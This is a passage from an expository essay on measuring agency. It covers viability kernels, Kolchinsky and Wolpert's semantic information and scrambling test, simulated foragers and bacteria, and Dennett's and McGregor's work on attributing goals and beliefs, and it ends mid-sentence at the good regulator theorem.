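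Aubin also defines an *invariance kernel*, which contains the states from which every course of action stays viable. If the creature can stay or move, and viable means alive, the invariance kernel is empty, since the creature can starve from any state by going to N or remaining there. Its survival therefore depends on what it does. The two kernels are the same for a system with only one possible action and no randomness, such as a boulder.

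From every state in the viability kernel, some action keeps the creature in the kernel, but the creature may not be able to tell which one. In F1 it has to stay and in N1 it has to move, while in the other four states either action works. A creature that senses neither its place nor its energy must begin with the same action in both F1 and N1, so it cannot be sure of surviving from both. The best fixed plan works from five of the six states. Tsiokos makes explicit the kernel's assumption that the choice of action can depend on the current state. Whether the creature can choose this way depends on its sensors, so two observers who agree on the viable set can still disagree because they have chosen different interfaces.

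### Chance, time and the limits of computing

Tsiokos uses a stricter test for systems with random outcomes, in which an action is safe only if every outcome with a probability above zero stays in the set. Suppose each attempt to move fails 1% of the time and leaves the creature where it was. In N1, a failed move is now fatal, so the procedure discards N1, then N2, then N3. The kernel shrinks from six states to three, as if the creature could not move. But a creature that starts in N3 and keeps trying to reach the food dies only if it fails three times in a row, a one-in-a-million chance.

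In one of Tsiokos's simulations, a state is safe if the system has at least one unit of its energy budget left and no internal damage. Requiring no damage is stricter than requiring survival, and Tsiokos calls it a "deliberate modeling choice". Across 64 combinations of noise and repair costs, the kernel ranged from 56 states to none. When the kernel is empty, no policy can guarantee that the system keeps some energy and stays undamaged, but the system may still survive with damage.

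Patrick Saint-Pierre devised an algorithm that computes a kernel by working on whole sets of states, but Aubin notes that its tables become very large when a system has more than four or five variables. Simulating individual courses takes less memory, but no finite simulation can show that a system stays viable for ever. For example, the creature that cannot move would still be alive at the end of a two-step simulation that starts in N3.

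Replacing continuous time with steps can also change the answer. A common model of population growth is *x*′ = *rx*(1 − *x*), where *x* is the population as a fraction of what the environment can support. In continuous time, a population that starts between 0 and 1 stays there. If we instead use the same formula to give the next value directly, *x*<sub>n+1</sub> = *rx*<sub>n</sub>(1 − *x*<sub>n</sub>), and set *r* = 5, a population of 0.5 goes to 1.25, outside the range. When *r* is greater than 4, the kernel contains only scattered, isolated-looking points. Aubin warns against this shortcut and shows that a proper conversion to steps keeps the whole range viable. The two formulas predict different populations, so at most one of them can be correct for a given real population. An observer may choose how finely to record time, but the rule for each step has to follow from the dynamics.

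### Three viability functions

A state is either in a viable set or outside it. Ashby allowed for finer classifications, such as a *viability function*, which assigns a number to how far a system still exists or functions. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, need such a function because they measure how much a system's viability falls when they scramble its information about its environment. They discuss three candidates, each applied to a probability distribution over the system's possible states *x* at a chosen time *τ*.

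The one they adopt is negative entropy:

*V* = −*H*(*X*<sub>τ</sub>) = Σ *p*(*x*) log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*x*)

Entropy *H* is the uncertainty about the state, so viability is highest when the system is certain to be in one particular state. The idea is that living things occupy a tiny fraction of the arrangements their atoms could take. Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite an estimate that the possible arrangements of an *E. coli* bacterium outnumber the living ones by a factor of about 2<sup>46,000,000</sup>. A system whose state is very uncertain is therefore unlikely to be in a living arrangement, whichever arrangements those are.

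For a smaller example of the limit, suppose a system has 2<sup>20</sup> possible states, of which 2<sup>10</sup> are viable, and let *P* be the probability that it is in a viable one. Its entropy *H* is at most 1 bit for whether the state is viable, plus 10 bits for which state it is if it is viable, or 20 bits if it isn't. Hence *H* ≤ 1 + 10*P* + 20(1 − *P*), so *P* ≤ (21 − *H*)/10. If the entropy is 18 bits, the system has at most a 30% chance of being viable. If the entropy is 2 bits, the formula sets no limit below 100%, but the system could still have no chance of being viable.

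Low entropy is therefore necessary for a high chance of being viable, but not sufficient. As Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge, a distribution can have low entropy and lie almost entirely outside the viable set. If the observer treats death as a single state, a creature that is certainly dead has an entropy of 0, the best possible score. A creature that is equally likely to be in F1, F2 or F3 has an entropy of about 1.58 bits and scores worse, although it is certainly alive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's remedy is to add the uncertainty within each coarse-grained state. If a dead creature could be in any of 1,024 equally likely arrangements, its entropy is 10 bits and it scores −10. The function therefore ranks the living creature above the dead one only if the observer has counted the arrangements a dead creature could be in.

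Negative entropy also takes no account of identity. A rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy, so a human who turned into a rhinoceros might lose no viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that whether this is a drawback depends partly on what we mean by self-maintenance, but it would clearly be one for a physician.

The second candidate avoids these problems by naming the viable set *A*:

*V* = *p*(*X*<sub>τ</sub> ∈ *A*)

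This is the probability that the system is viable at time *τ*. The strict kernel excluded the creature that starts in N3 and sometimes fails to move, but this measure gives it a score of at least 0.999999. However, someone has to specify *A*, which can be difficult. We may be confident that *E. coli* has a viable set without being able to say which of its possible arrangements belong to that set.

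The score also depends on *τ*. A creature that cannot move and starts in N3 scores 1 after two steps and 0 after three. Because the function uses only the state at time *τ*, the score may not reflect earlier failures. If viable means having at least 2 energy, a creature that goes from F2 to N1 and back to F3 scores 1 after two steps, even though it was not viable after the first.

The third candidate draws on the common claim that living systems must stay out of thermodynamic equilibrium. It measures the distance between the actual distribution *p* and the equilibrium distribution *π*:

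*V* = *D*<sub>KL</sub>(*p* ‖ *π*) = Σ *p*(*x*) ln (*p*(*x*)/*π*(*x*))

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are the same. Multiplying it by the temperature and Boltzmann's constant gives the most work one could extract by letting the system settle into equilibrium with a single heat bath.

But an open system generally has no equilibrium distribution to compare it with. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's example is a Bénard cell, a pattern of circulating fluid that forms between a hot surface and a cold one. The pattern becomes steady, but heat keeps flowing through the fluid, so the cell is not at equilibrium and the formula may be undefined. We could measure the strength of the flows instead, but Kolchinsky and Wolpert see no clear link between that and a system's ability to maintain itself. Even where an equilibrium exists, distance from it can be a poor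 guide to life, since a corpse just taken out of liquid nitrogen is far from equilibrium with a warm room.

### Viability functions and utility functions

Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist analysing a system determines its viability function. This is awkward because they criticise theories of meaningful information that start from a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how well it serves a goal. They argue that if a scientist supplies the goal, the information has meaning for the scientist and not for the system. They offer three reasons to think this objection applies less to viability functions.

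One requirement is that a viability function must be well defined for any physical system, "whether a rock, a human, a city, a galaxy", while utility functions are usually defined for particular scenarios. This does restrict the scientist, who can't invent one formula for bacteria and another for rocks to get the verdicts they expect. But many quantities, such as mass, are defined for every physical system without being measures of success. Two of the three candidates also have trouble meeting the requirement, because one needs a viable set for each system and another needs an equilibrium that may not exist. Negative entropy does better, but only after the scientist has chosen a boundary, a set of states and a probability distribution.

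Kolchinsky and Wolpert also argue that an agent must almost always continue to exist to achieve anything else, so a reasonable viability function captures something that nearly all utility functions share. This is their best reason, and it explains why survival is a sensible default when we know nothing about a system's goals. There are exceptions, such as a torpedo, which destroys itself when it reaches its target. More importantly, an agent needs to remain able to act, and low entropy does not ensure that. A person frozen solid may have lower entropy than a healthy one but can no longer pursue anything. The argument supports using some measure of survival, but it doesn't settle whether the creature's threshold should be an energy of 1 or 2.

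Their last reason is that it may be possible in principle to derive a viability function objectively, for example from the system's *attractors*, the states or cycles into which its dynamics settle. This would greatly reduce the scientist's freedom. The creature that cannot move has two attractors. It ends up in F3 if it starts at the food and dead if it starts anywhere else. Neither corresponds to "alive and away from the food", so a scientist who relied on attractors would have no reason to adopt that standard. But death is also a very stable attractor. The dynamics determine which starting points lead to F3 and which lead to death, but not which outcome counts as the creature's continuing to exist.

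## Measuring agency by the information a system needs to persist

A boulder and a bacterium may both stay in their viable sets for the next hour, so their viability scores won't show which of them survives because of how it responds to its surroundings. Kolchinsky and Wolpert test for this by imagining that a system's state no longer matches its environment. If the system would then last for less time, it has *semantic information*, their term for the information about its environment that it needs to stay viable. They propose that the more semantic information a system has, the more it counts as an autonomous agent.

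"Information" here means only a statistical correlation between states of the system and states of the environment. In this sense, the width of a tree ring carries information about the rainfall in a past summer, whether or not the tree benefits from it.

### The scrambling test

An observer must first choose the system *X*, the environment *Y*, the timescale *τ*, and a starting distribution *p*(*x*<sub>0</sub>, *y*<sub>0</sub>), which gives the probability of each combination of initial system and environment states. The starting distribution matters because correlation is defined over a range of possible cases, not a single one. A stopped clock that happens to show the right time carries no information about the hour, because its hands would be in the same position at any other hour.

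The test then goes as follows:

1. Run the dynamics from the starting distribution until time *τ*, and calculate the system's viability.
2. Go back to the start and scramble the pairs. The same system states and the same environment states occur in the same proportions, but chance decides which goes with which, so *p*(*x*<sub>0</sub>, *y*<sub>0</sub>) becomes *p*(*x*<sub>0</sub>)*p*(*y*<sub>0</sub>).
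3. Run the same dynamics until time *τ* and calculate the viability again.
4. Subtract the second figure from the first.

The result is the *viability value* of the information:

Δ*V* = *V*(actual distribution of *X*<sub>τ</sub>) − *V*(scrambled distribution of *X*<sub>τ</sub>)

A positive value means the information helps the system persist, and a negative value means the information harms it. For the negative case, Kolchinsky and Wolpert give the example of a mutant bacterium that senses the direction of food and swims away from it.

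The viability value doesn't measure how much of the information matters for survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe a system with 1 bit of information about which of two equally likely places contains food, and 1,000 bits about its surroundings that have no effect on its survival. Scrambling all 1,001 bits lowers the system's viability, but only the loss of the bit about food causes the drop.

To find that one, they scramble part of the information at a time. They use a coarse-graining function *φ*, which merges states of the environment that the system will no longer be able to tell apart. Under this partial scrambling, the system's state depends on the environment only through the merged version:

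*p*<sub>φ</sub>(*x*<sub>0</sub> | *y*<sub>0</sub>) = *p*(*x*<sub>0</sub> | *φ*(*y*<sub>0</sub>))

If *φ* merges nothing, all the information survives, and if it merges everything, none does. The amount of semantic information is the least mutual information that any *φ* can leave without changing the viability at time *τ*:

*S* = min<sub>φ</sub> *I*<sub>φ</sub>(*X*<sub>0</sub>; *Y*<sub>0</sub>), subject to *V*<sub>φ</sub> = *V*<sub>actual</sub>

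In the example, the best *φ* keeps the two food locations apart and merges everything else, so *S* is 1 bit. The *semantic efficiency* is the ratio of semantic information to total mutual information, here about 0.1%.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert also simulated an agent in a row of five places. The agent starts in the middle, knows which place contains food, and walks there. It can eat from one place away. Knowing the location takes log<sub>2</sub> 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. But if the food is in the second, third or fourth place, the agent can eat at once, so it doesn't need to know which of the three contains the food. Treating those three places as one leaves 1.37 bits, so the efficiency is 1.37/2.32, or about 0.6.

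The value of this information was 22.1 bits. It can exceed the amount of information, 2.32 bits, because the 2.32 bits are about where the food is, while the 22.1 bits are a difference in the agent's entropy five steps later. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call the ratio of the value to the mutual information, here about 9.5, the *thermodynamic multiplier*. It can be far larger. In their hypothetical example, a hamburger containing a million joules is in one of two places. Its location is one bit of information, and acquiring one bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules of work. A system without that bit misses the hamburger half the time and loses half a million joules on average, enough in principle to lower its entropy by more than 10<sup>26</sup> bits.

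There can also be more than one best *φ*. Suppose a system knows where two equally good meals are but has time to reach only one. Scrambling its knowledge of either meal does no harm as long as it still knows where the other is. Even after making every choice the measure requires, the observer can say how much semantic information the system has but not which meal that information is about.

### A rock, a hurricane and a bird

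Kolchinsky and Wolpert illustrate the test with three thought experiments, for which they give no calculations.

| System | Environment | Timescale | How to scramble | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks | Fields | One year | Swap rocks between fields | Very low |
| Hurricanes | Summertime Caribbean sea and air | One hour | Move them to other places with warm sea and cool air | Low |
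| Birds that have hidden food | Forest | One year | Move them to random surroundings | High |

The rock lasts because it changes slowly, and it would crumble no faster in another field. Jonas contrasted this "inertial persistence" with the persistence of living things, and the test separates the two without anyone having to look inside the rock. The hurricane is harder to exclude because it is far from equilibrium and lasts only while energy flows through it from warm sea to cool air, so a definition of agency based on such activity would include it. It scores low on the test because it can persist over any warm sea and doesn't need to match the particular one it is in. The bird does need to match its particular forest, because its memory of where it hid its food would be useless in another.

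These judgments depend on the timescale. A well-fed bird won't starve within an hour, so over that period its memory of the hiding places adds very little to its chance of survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert advise choosing a timescale over which information could affect survival. For humans, that ranges from about 100 milliseconds, the fastest reaction time, to about 100 years.

The verdict on the hurricane also depends on the starting distribution. Suppose half the storms in it are strong and over warm water, and half are weak and over cool water. Suppose also that a storm will be strong two days later if and only if it is now strong and over warm water. Without scrambling, half the storms are strong after two days. With scrambling, only a quarter start out both strong and over warm water, so only a quarter are strong after two days. If viability is the probability of being a strong storm,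 the value of the information is ½ − ¼ = ¼.

The test shows that a storm's survival depends on a match with its surroundings, but not how that match came about. A storm can score high without steering towards warm water. A high score is therefore weaker evidence for agency than a low score is against it, at least when the information is present from the start.

### Stored and observed information

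The bird's memory is an example of *stored* semantic information, which the system has at time 0. A bacterium that has just landed in a dish may have none, but it soon starts to sense where the food is. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call the part of this new information that it needs in order to persist *observed* semantic information, and note that writers on autonomous agents have mostly focused on this kind.

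They measure the flow of new information by *transfer entropy*, which is how much the present state of the environment tells us about the system's next state beyond what the system's own present state already tells us. Adding this up over time gives

*T* = Σ<sub>t</sub> *I*(*X*<sub>t+1</sub>; *Y*<sub>t</sub> | *X*<sub>t</sub>)

Scrambling now changes the dynamics but not the starting distribution. At each step the system responds to the merged state *φ*(*Y*<sub>t</sub>) instead of *Y*<sub>t</sub>, while the environment responds to the system as before. The amount of observed semantic information is the smallest *T* for which the viability at time *τ* is unchanged.

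Suppose a system starts with no information about which of two places contains food, senses the food's location in the first step and then goes to it. Its stored semantic information is zero, because there is no initial information to scramble. If what the system senses is scrambled, it will go to the right place only half the time, so its observed semantic information is above zero. Two observers who agree on the boundary, the timescale and the viability function can therefore reach different results if one measures stored information and the other measures observed information.

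A system's persistence can also depend on information that flows from it to its environment. An artificial pancreas measures a person's blood glucose and supplies insulin automatically. If the device counts as part of the environment, the person's survival depends on what the environment detects about them. The same flow is internal if the device counts as part of the person.

The measure also treats the two sides of an exchange differently, because it uses the viability of only one side. With plasticity and empowerment, one side's score is always the other side's too. A bacterium in a nutrient solution may need information about the solution, but Kolchinsky and Wolpert don't expect the solution to have semantic information about the bacterium. A viability function is supposed to be defined for any physical system, so an observer could use the solution's viability instead, but would first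 have to decide what counts as the solution persisting.

### When the viability function reverses the sign

The choice of viability function can determine whether information counts as helpful or harmful. Suppose food is in one of two equally likely places. A system that knows where the food is but always goes to the other place dies. If an observer scrambles its knowledge, it goes to the right place and survives half the time.

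If viability is the probability of survival, it is 0 with the information and ½ without it, so the information is worth −½.

Now suppose that viability is negative entropy. Let there be a single microstate (a complete physical arrangement) in which the system is alive, and let the dead state have *k* bits of internal entropy, which means 2<sup>k</sup> equally likely arrangements. With the information, the system is certainly dead, so its entropy is *k* and its viability is −*k*. Without it, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the system is alive, plus *k* bits in the half of cases in which it is dead. Its viability is therefore −(1 + *k*/2), and the information is worth

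Δ*V* = −*k* + 1 + *k*/2 = 1 − *k*/2 bits.

| Viability function | With the information | Scrambled | Value | Amount of semantic information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of survival | 0 | ½ | −½ | 1 bit |
| Negative entropy, *k* = 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 1 bit |
| Negative entropy, *k* = 2 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Negative entropy, *k* = 10 | −10 | −6 | −4 | 1 bit |
| Negative entropy, *k* = 100 | −100 | −51 | −49 | 1 bit |

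When *k* is below 2, the information that kills the system has a positive value, because it makes the outcome certain and negative entropy is higher when the outcome is certain, even if that outcome is death. When *k* is exactly 2, scrambling does not change viability, so the system has no semantic information, even though its knowledge still determines whether it faces certain death or an even chance of survival.

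An observer who records only "dead" sets *k* to 0, because this merges all the ways of being dead into one. An observer who tracks the arrangement of the corpse uses a larger *k* and may get a value of the opposite sign, even though the two agree about everything that happens. If there are also many ways of being alive, with *m* bits of internal entropy, the value becomes 1 − (*k* − *m*)/2, so it depends on how many more ways there are of being dead than of being alive. For a real bacterium the excess is enormous, so a full physical count gives the expected negative value. Setting *k* to 0 for a real corpse is a mistake under Kolchinsky and Wolpert's remedy, which adds internal entropy.

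In a simulation, though, the modeller decides how many ways there are of being dead. Kolchinsky and Wolpert gave the dead state in their five-place model 100 bits, so each percentage point of extra risk of death costs about 1 bit of viability. In a variant in which the agent walks away from the food, its information was worth −13.7 bits. With 200 bits for the dead state, the values in both versions would be roughly twice as large. (The formula for viability in their appendix lacks its minus sign, and anyone who used it as printed would get the wrong sign for every value.)

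The quantity of information passing through a system doesn't determine the sign of its effect on viability either. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, compared two controllers that had to produce an output matching a random bit. The signal passed through a sensor, an internal channel and an actuator, which flipped it at random with probabilities of 10%, 5% and 10%. One controller passed the signal on, while the other inverted it by design. In both, the three links carried 0.53, 0.71 and 0.53 bits. Over 100,000 trials each, the first controller's output matched the bit 78.8% of the time and the second's 21.2%. If viability is the probability of a correct output, scrambling the signal would bring either controller to 50%, so the same quantity of information raises viability by 0.288 in the first and lowers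 it by 0.288 in the second.

LuValle and colleagues also prove that success at this task requires some information. If a controller has an error rate *ε* below one half, each link must carry at least 1 − *h*(*ε*) bits, where *h*(*ε*) is the entropy of an event with probability *ε*. For a success rate of 78.8%, that is about 0.25 bits. The proof assumes that the controller can't predict the bit and that the bit can't influence the output by any other route. The experimenter's requirement that the output match the bit, rather than the proof, determines which controller is succeeding. Under the opposite requirement, the two controllers would swap scores.

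### A forager with a noisy sensor

In *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback, Kolchinsky and colleagues (2023) applied the measure to a simulated animal searching for food. The animal moves across a square at constant speed, burning fuel. Food appears at random places and decays. The animal can detect food within a distance *R* and collect it within a shorter distance *r*. When it detects food, it turns towards the food and moves in a straight line until it collects an item. It dies when its fuel runs out, and its viability is its average lifetime.

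In the main simulations, *R* was four times *r*, the square was 100*r* wide and held 1,000 items at the start, and each item was worth a tenth of a full tank. The forager began with half a tank. Sowinski and colleagues scrambled the forager's information by adding noise to its sensor, so that its heading could be wrong by any angle up to *πη* radians on either side. The sensor is perfect when *η* = 0 and useless when *η* = 1, and each detection supplies log<sub>2</sub>(1/*η*) bits. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels.

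A little noise hardly shortened the forager's life, but beyond a certain level its average lifetime fell steeply. Geometry explains where the fall begins. A forager that sets off towards food at distance *R* will pass within *r* of it as long as its heading is wrong by no more than arcsin(*r*/*R*). The threshold is therefore

*T*<sub>c</sub> = log<sub>2</sub>(*π* / arcsin(*r*/*R*)).

With *R* = 4*r*, the forager's heading can be off by about 14.5° on either side, so it needs 3.6 bits per detection. If it could detect food at 10*r*, it would need about 5 bits, because a more distant target requires a more accurate heading. The threshold doesn't depend on the forager's speed or on how fast it burns fuel.

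The value of the information depends on the forager's speed, because a faster forager runs into more food by chance. With a useless sensor and the speed used in the main simulations, the formula gives an average lifetime of 0.83 times what a full tank would allow, compared with 0.5 for a forager that found nothing. As the speed approaches two and a half times that speed, the average lifetime grows without limit even with a useless sensor.

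Sowinski and colleagues report that their results don't depend on the choice of viability function. The shape of the curve and the threshold stayed the same when they replaced the average lifetime with the median or any other percentile. The threshold also stayed the same across four ways of searching for food when none was in range: travelling in straight lines, wandering at random, alternating between searching and travelling, and moving at speeds that vary widely.

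This is good evidence that the threshold doesn't depend on using averages. But all the viability functions they compared summarise how long the forager lives, and other functions can remove the threshold. If viability is the probability of being alive after a period that a quarter of a tank would cover, every forager scores 1 however noisy its sensor, because it starts with half a tank. None of its information then counts as semantic.

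Sowinski and colleagues describe viability as "endogenously defined", or defined by the system itself, whereas Kolchinsky and Wolpert had acknowledged that the scientist determines it. Each description fits part of the model. Once the rules are set, the simulation determines how long a forager with a given sensor will live. But the researchers chose to treat an empty tank as death and a longer life as a better one. They acknowledge in passing that "system existence" could be defined differently.

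### How much loss to tolerate

The forager's plateau slopes slightly, because an slightly inaccurate heading still leads to the food but by a longer route, which uses more fuel. Under Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition, scrambling must leave viability exactly unchanged, so even the smallest error would count as a loss. The forager would then need a perfect sensor, which supplies infinitely many bits per detection. The figure of 3.6 bits instead measures how much information the forager needs to avoid a steep fall in its lifetime.

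Brand, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Information in MC*, made the tolerance explicit. They simulated a bacterium on a grid of 10 by 10 cells with a moving source of nutrients. The bacterium counts the nutrients around it, up to a maximum of 9. It keeps its direction if the count is above zero and hasn't fallen, and otherwise moves at random. They limited how high the bacterium could count and measured the proportion of 20,000 simulated bacteria that were still alive after 200 steps. They accepted any limit that kept survival within 10% of the normal rate. Counting to 3 was enough when the source produced one nutrient per step, but the bacterium had to count to 4 when the source produced two or three. With more food around, a bacterium that can count only to 3 is more often at its limit, where it can't tell whether conditions are improving.

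*Foundations of Future Communication Systems* (2026) reports a talk in which Maurizio Magarini, who co-wrote the bacterium paper, concluded that the best chance of survival doesn't require the most mutual information. A designer could therefore give an artificial cell simpler sensors with little loss in its chance of survival. The 10% tolerance suits that purpose, but no property of the bacterium determines that figure, and a stricter tolerance could require a higher count.

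### Planets and cancer cells

Researchers have since extended the method to systems with less obvious boundaries. *Exo-Daisy World* (Sowinski, Ghoshal and Frank, 2024) models a planet where black daisies absorb sunlight and white daisies reflect it, which helps to regulate the temperature. The model has four variables: the area covered by each kind of daisy, the planet's temperature and the brightness of its star. These can be divided into an agent and an environment in 14 ways. Sowinski and colleagues chose the daisies as the agent, which they considered the most natural division, and defined viability as the expected share of the habitable area that the daisies cover.

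Viability rose sharply at about 2.5 and 3.5 bits of mutual information between daisies and environment, then levelled off. The study did not scramble this correlation, because testing every possible intervention would have taken too much computation. The curve therefore shows that daisies do well when they are strongly correlated with their environment, but not that they do well because of the correlation, so the study doesn't claim to have found a strict semantic threshold. The exact numbers also depend on how finely the variables were divided into bins.

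*On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (Lekić, Zoofaghari and colleagues, 2025) treats a cancer cell as the system and the drug around it as the environment. The viability function measures the cell's health, but the goal is to minimise it. Lekić and colleagues define semantic information as the smallest channel capacity, among the treatments they compare, that brings the cell's viability to within 0.01 of its minimum. When they varied how fast the source releases the drug, this capacity was 2.135 bits per second at a timescale of 20 milliseconds, corresponding to a release rate of 2,909 particles per second. Raising the rate to 4,000 made almost no further difference to viability, so the extra capacity is meaningless by their definition.

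They also change properties of the drug and its delivery, whereas the original method scrambles what the cell detects. Their figure is useful to a doctor who wants to kill the cell with as little of the drug as possible. Because the doctor sets the standard of success, the figure doesn't measure information that the cell needs for any purpose of its own.

These applications are all computer models, in which the modeller knows every state and can rerun the simulation with the information scrambled. *The Physics of Life* (2025), a review of information in living systems, outlines an experiment in a flow reactor, a vessel through which chemicals pass continuously. In a laboratory, the experimenter would have to scramble the information physically without causing other damage that also shortens the system's life.

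## Attributing goals and beliefs to any system

Scrambling a system's information requires detailed knowledge of how the system works, but we usually judge people and animals without such knowledge. When we see someone running towards a bus stop, we suppose they want to catch the bus and believe it is about to leave, and we predict they will slow down if it drives off. Daniel Dennett built a theory on this habit, starting with *Intentional Systems* (1971). The theory suggests another test for agency, which is whether we can predict a system's behaviour by attributing goals and beliefs to it, but some description of this kind fits almost anything.

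### The intentional stance

Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the *physical stance*, we predict from the system's physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, we assume that the system will work as designed. Anyone can tell from the dial when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but predicting what the clock will do when full of liquid helium requires physics. From the *intentional stance*, we treat the system as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act to get what it wants.

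This strategy almost always works for people, and often for other animals and chess programs. An electrician once explained to Dennett how to protect equipment from lightning by saying that lightning wants the best path to the ground but can sometimes be tricked into taking a worse one. For Dennett, a believer is any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively using the intentional stance, so he does not try to separate systems that really have beliefs from those we only treat as if they did.

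This seems to let any object count as having beliefs and goals. Dennett's example is the lectern in the room where he was speaking. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent in that position would stay put, and so does the lectern. Dennett excludes it because we learn nothing new from the stance. We already knew what the lectern would do and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. With a person or a chess computer, the stance gives us predictions that we have no other practical way of making.

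But what is practical depends on who is predicting. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict our behaviour, including the closing prices on Wall Street, from the motions of particles. We would be as simple to them as a thermostat is to an engineer, so perhaps to them we would not be believers. Dennett replies that when a stockbroker phones in an order for 500 shares, the Martians could calculate every movement of his fingers and vocal cords, but they would not see that countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have had the same effect on the market. Someone who overhears a woman on the phone asking her husband to bring wine for dinner with his boss can predict that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. A Martian could predict this only by calculating the whole journey. Dennett concludes that an observer is free to adopt the stance or not,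 but that the facts about whether it would succeed are "perfectly objective".

### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counts a pattern in some data as real if the data can be described more briefly than by a bit-by-bit listing, whether or not anyone can find that description. His example is a grid of 900 dots that shows five black bars on a white background. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. An instruction such as "ten black, ten white, and so on" takes far fewer, and the sender can add a list of exceptions for any dots that don't fit.

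Picking out one dot among 900 takes about 10 bits, so listing nine wrong dots adds only about 90 bits. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, the list takes 2,250 bits, more than the 900 needed to send the whole picture. A better code can record which dots are wrong in about 730 bits, so the bars are still a real pattern, but a sender using the poorer code could overlook it. If half the dots are wrong, no code saves anything on average.

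Dennett also rules out shortening the description by simply naming the picture. The sender could call it "F" and transmit one letter, but only if the receiver already had a list of names. A system with a name for every possible 900-dot picture would need names up to 900 bits long. A short name for one case saves nothing once the list that defines it counts as part of the description.

To apply this to goals, Dennett uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. A cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with three comes on, and any other cell goes off. In principle, these cells could form a computer that plays chess, which one estimate puts at around 10<sup>13</sup> cells. To predict the game, an observer could apply the rule to every cell for hundreds of thousands of steps, or could work out White's best move. The second method takes far less work, but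 it sometimes fails because the program may play badly. Every cell is visible, so the chess player is a pattern that anyone can inspect rather than a guess about a hidden mechanism.

More than one pattern may be real, however. Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret the beliefs and desires of a woman called Ella differently. They usually make the same predictions but sometimes disagree, even on serious matters, and each treats their own failures as noise. Dennett holds that if both predict well over the long run, and neither can use the other's successes to improve, no deeper fact determines which of them has described her real beliefs, and the choice is "up to the observer".

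The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which express the same facts in different numbers. Dennett rejects the comparison because Brown and Jones make different predictions, whereas switching temperature scales changes no prediction. Because their predictions differ, no rule converts Brown's account of Ella into Jones's, so her beliefs depend on the observer more than velocity does.

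### A goal for every behaviour

McGregor and colleagues show how easy it is to find a goal that fits a system's behavior in their formal version of the intentional stance. They imagine a theorist who knows a system's *policy*, the probability of each action after every possible history of sensor values and actions, but nothing about what is inside the system. The theorist invents a *teleo-environment*, which responds to the system's actions with sensor values and, at each step, may also signal success. The system can't see this signal. If no other policy has a higher probability of producing at least one success, the theorist may say that the system believes it is in this environment and is trying to succeed there, even if the invented environment doesn't resemble the real one.

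Every system has at least one such interpretation, because the invented environment can be one where success never occurs, whatever the system does. Every policy then has the same zero chance of success, so every policy is optimal, and any system counts as perfectly rational, including a lectern, a hurricane or a pair of dice.

A stricter requirement is that a system's policy be the only best one for its goal. Anyone who knew the goal could then work out what the system will do. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves that the policies meeting this requirement are exactly the deterministic ones, which never leave an action to chance.

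The two pedestrian signals described earlier show why. One of them turns green with probability 0.3 at every step. It would behave the same way if someone drew up many timetables in advance and picked one at random. Its chance of success is the average for those timetables, so at least one fixed timetable does at least as well. The random signal is therefore never the only best policy.

The other signal turns green if someone has pressed the button since the last green. Imagine an environment with random button presses that grants success with probability ½ at each step, as long as the signal has always followed this rule. After one departure, success is impossible. A signal that never departs from the rule is certain to succeed eventually. A signal that departs at step *n* succeeds with probability at most 1 − (½)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is less than 1. Following the rule is therefore the only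 optimal policy. The same construction works for any deterministic system.

In effect, the theorist says the system believes it must do exactly what it does or fail. McGregor and colleagues suspect that explaining a real agent's behaviour this way will rarely, if ever, be useful. But their framework provides no way to rank interpretations, which they regard as a crucial gap.

If a system has unlimited memory and computing power, we can always attribute beliefs to it that change sensibly as it learns more, but there is still more than one way to do this. Suppose a lost hiker sends a text message that has a 90% chance of reaching the rescuers, but the phone can't show whether it arrived. What the hiker does next matters only if the message failed, so the hiker climbs a hill and sends it again. One observer can say that the hiker now believes the message failed. McGregor and colleagues call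 this kind of updating "value-laden filtering", because it follows Bayes' rule but also assumes that success has not yet happened. Another observer can say that the hiker believes the message probably arrived, but plans only for the case in which it didn't. Climbing the hill is the best action under both interpretations, but they differ on whether the hiker thinks help is coming.

Limits on a system's memory can change which policy is best. In a simple version of the absent-minded driver puzzle, a driver has to take the second of two identical-looking exits but can't remember whether they have passed the first. A driver who always turns takes the wrong exit, and one who never turns misses both. Tossing a coin at each exit gives a ¼ chance of success, which is the best a driver without memory can do. A random policy can therefore be the only optimal one among policies that need no memory.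 McGregor and colleagues suspect that such limits could help show which interpretations of a system are better. This would be progress, because researchers can often find out how much memory a system has by examining it.

Another way to narrow the choice is to keep the environment fixed and look only for the goal. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from behaviour, usually works this way. Even then, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because every action has an expected return of zero and so all actions tie for best. Researchers need some further reason to prefer a more informative reward.

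### The good regulator theorem

A regulator keeps something within limits, which might seem to require knowledge of what it regulates. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Virgo and colleagues point out that the proof covers only regulators that are not needlessly complex. Researchers have since built many artificial agents that do their tasks with no apparent model inside. Virgo and colleagues' own theorem covers every good regulator, but in it the observer attributes the model to the regulator.

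They describe the agent and its environment as two machines:

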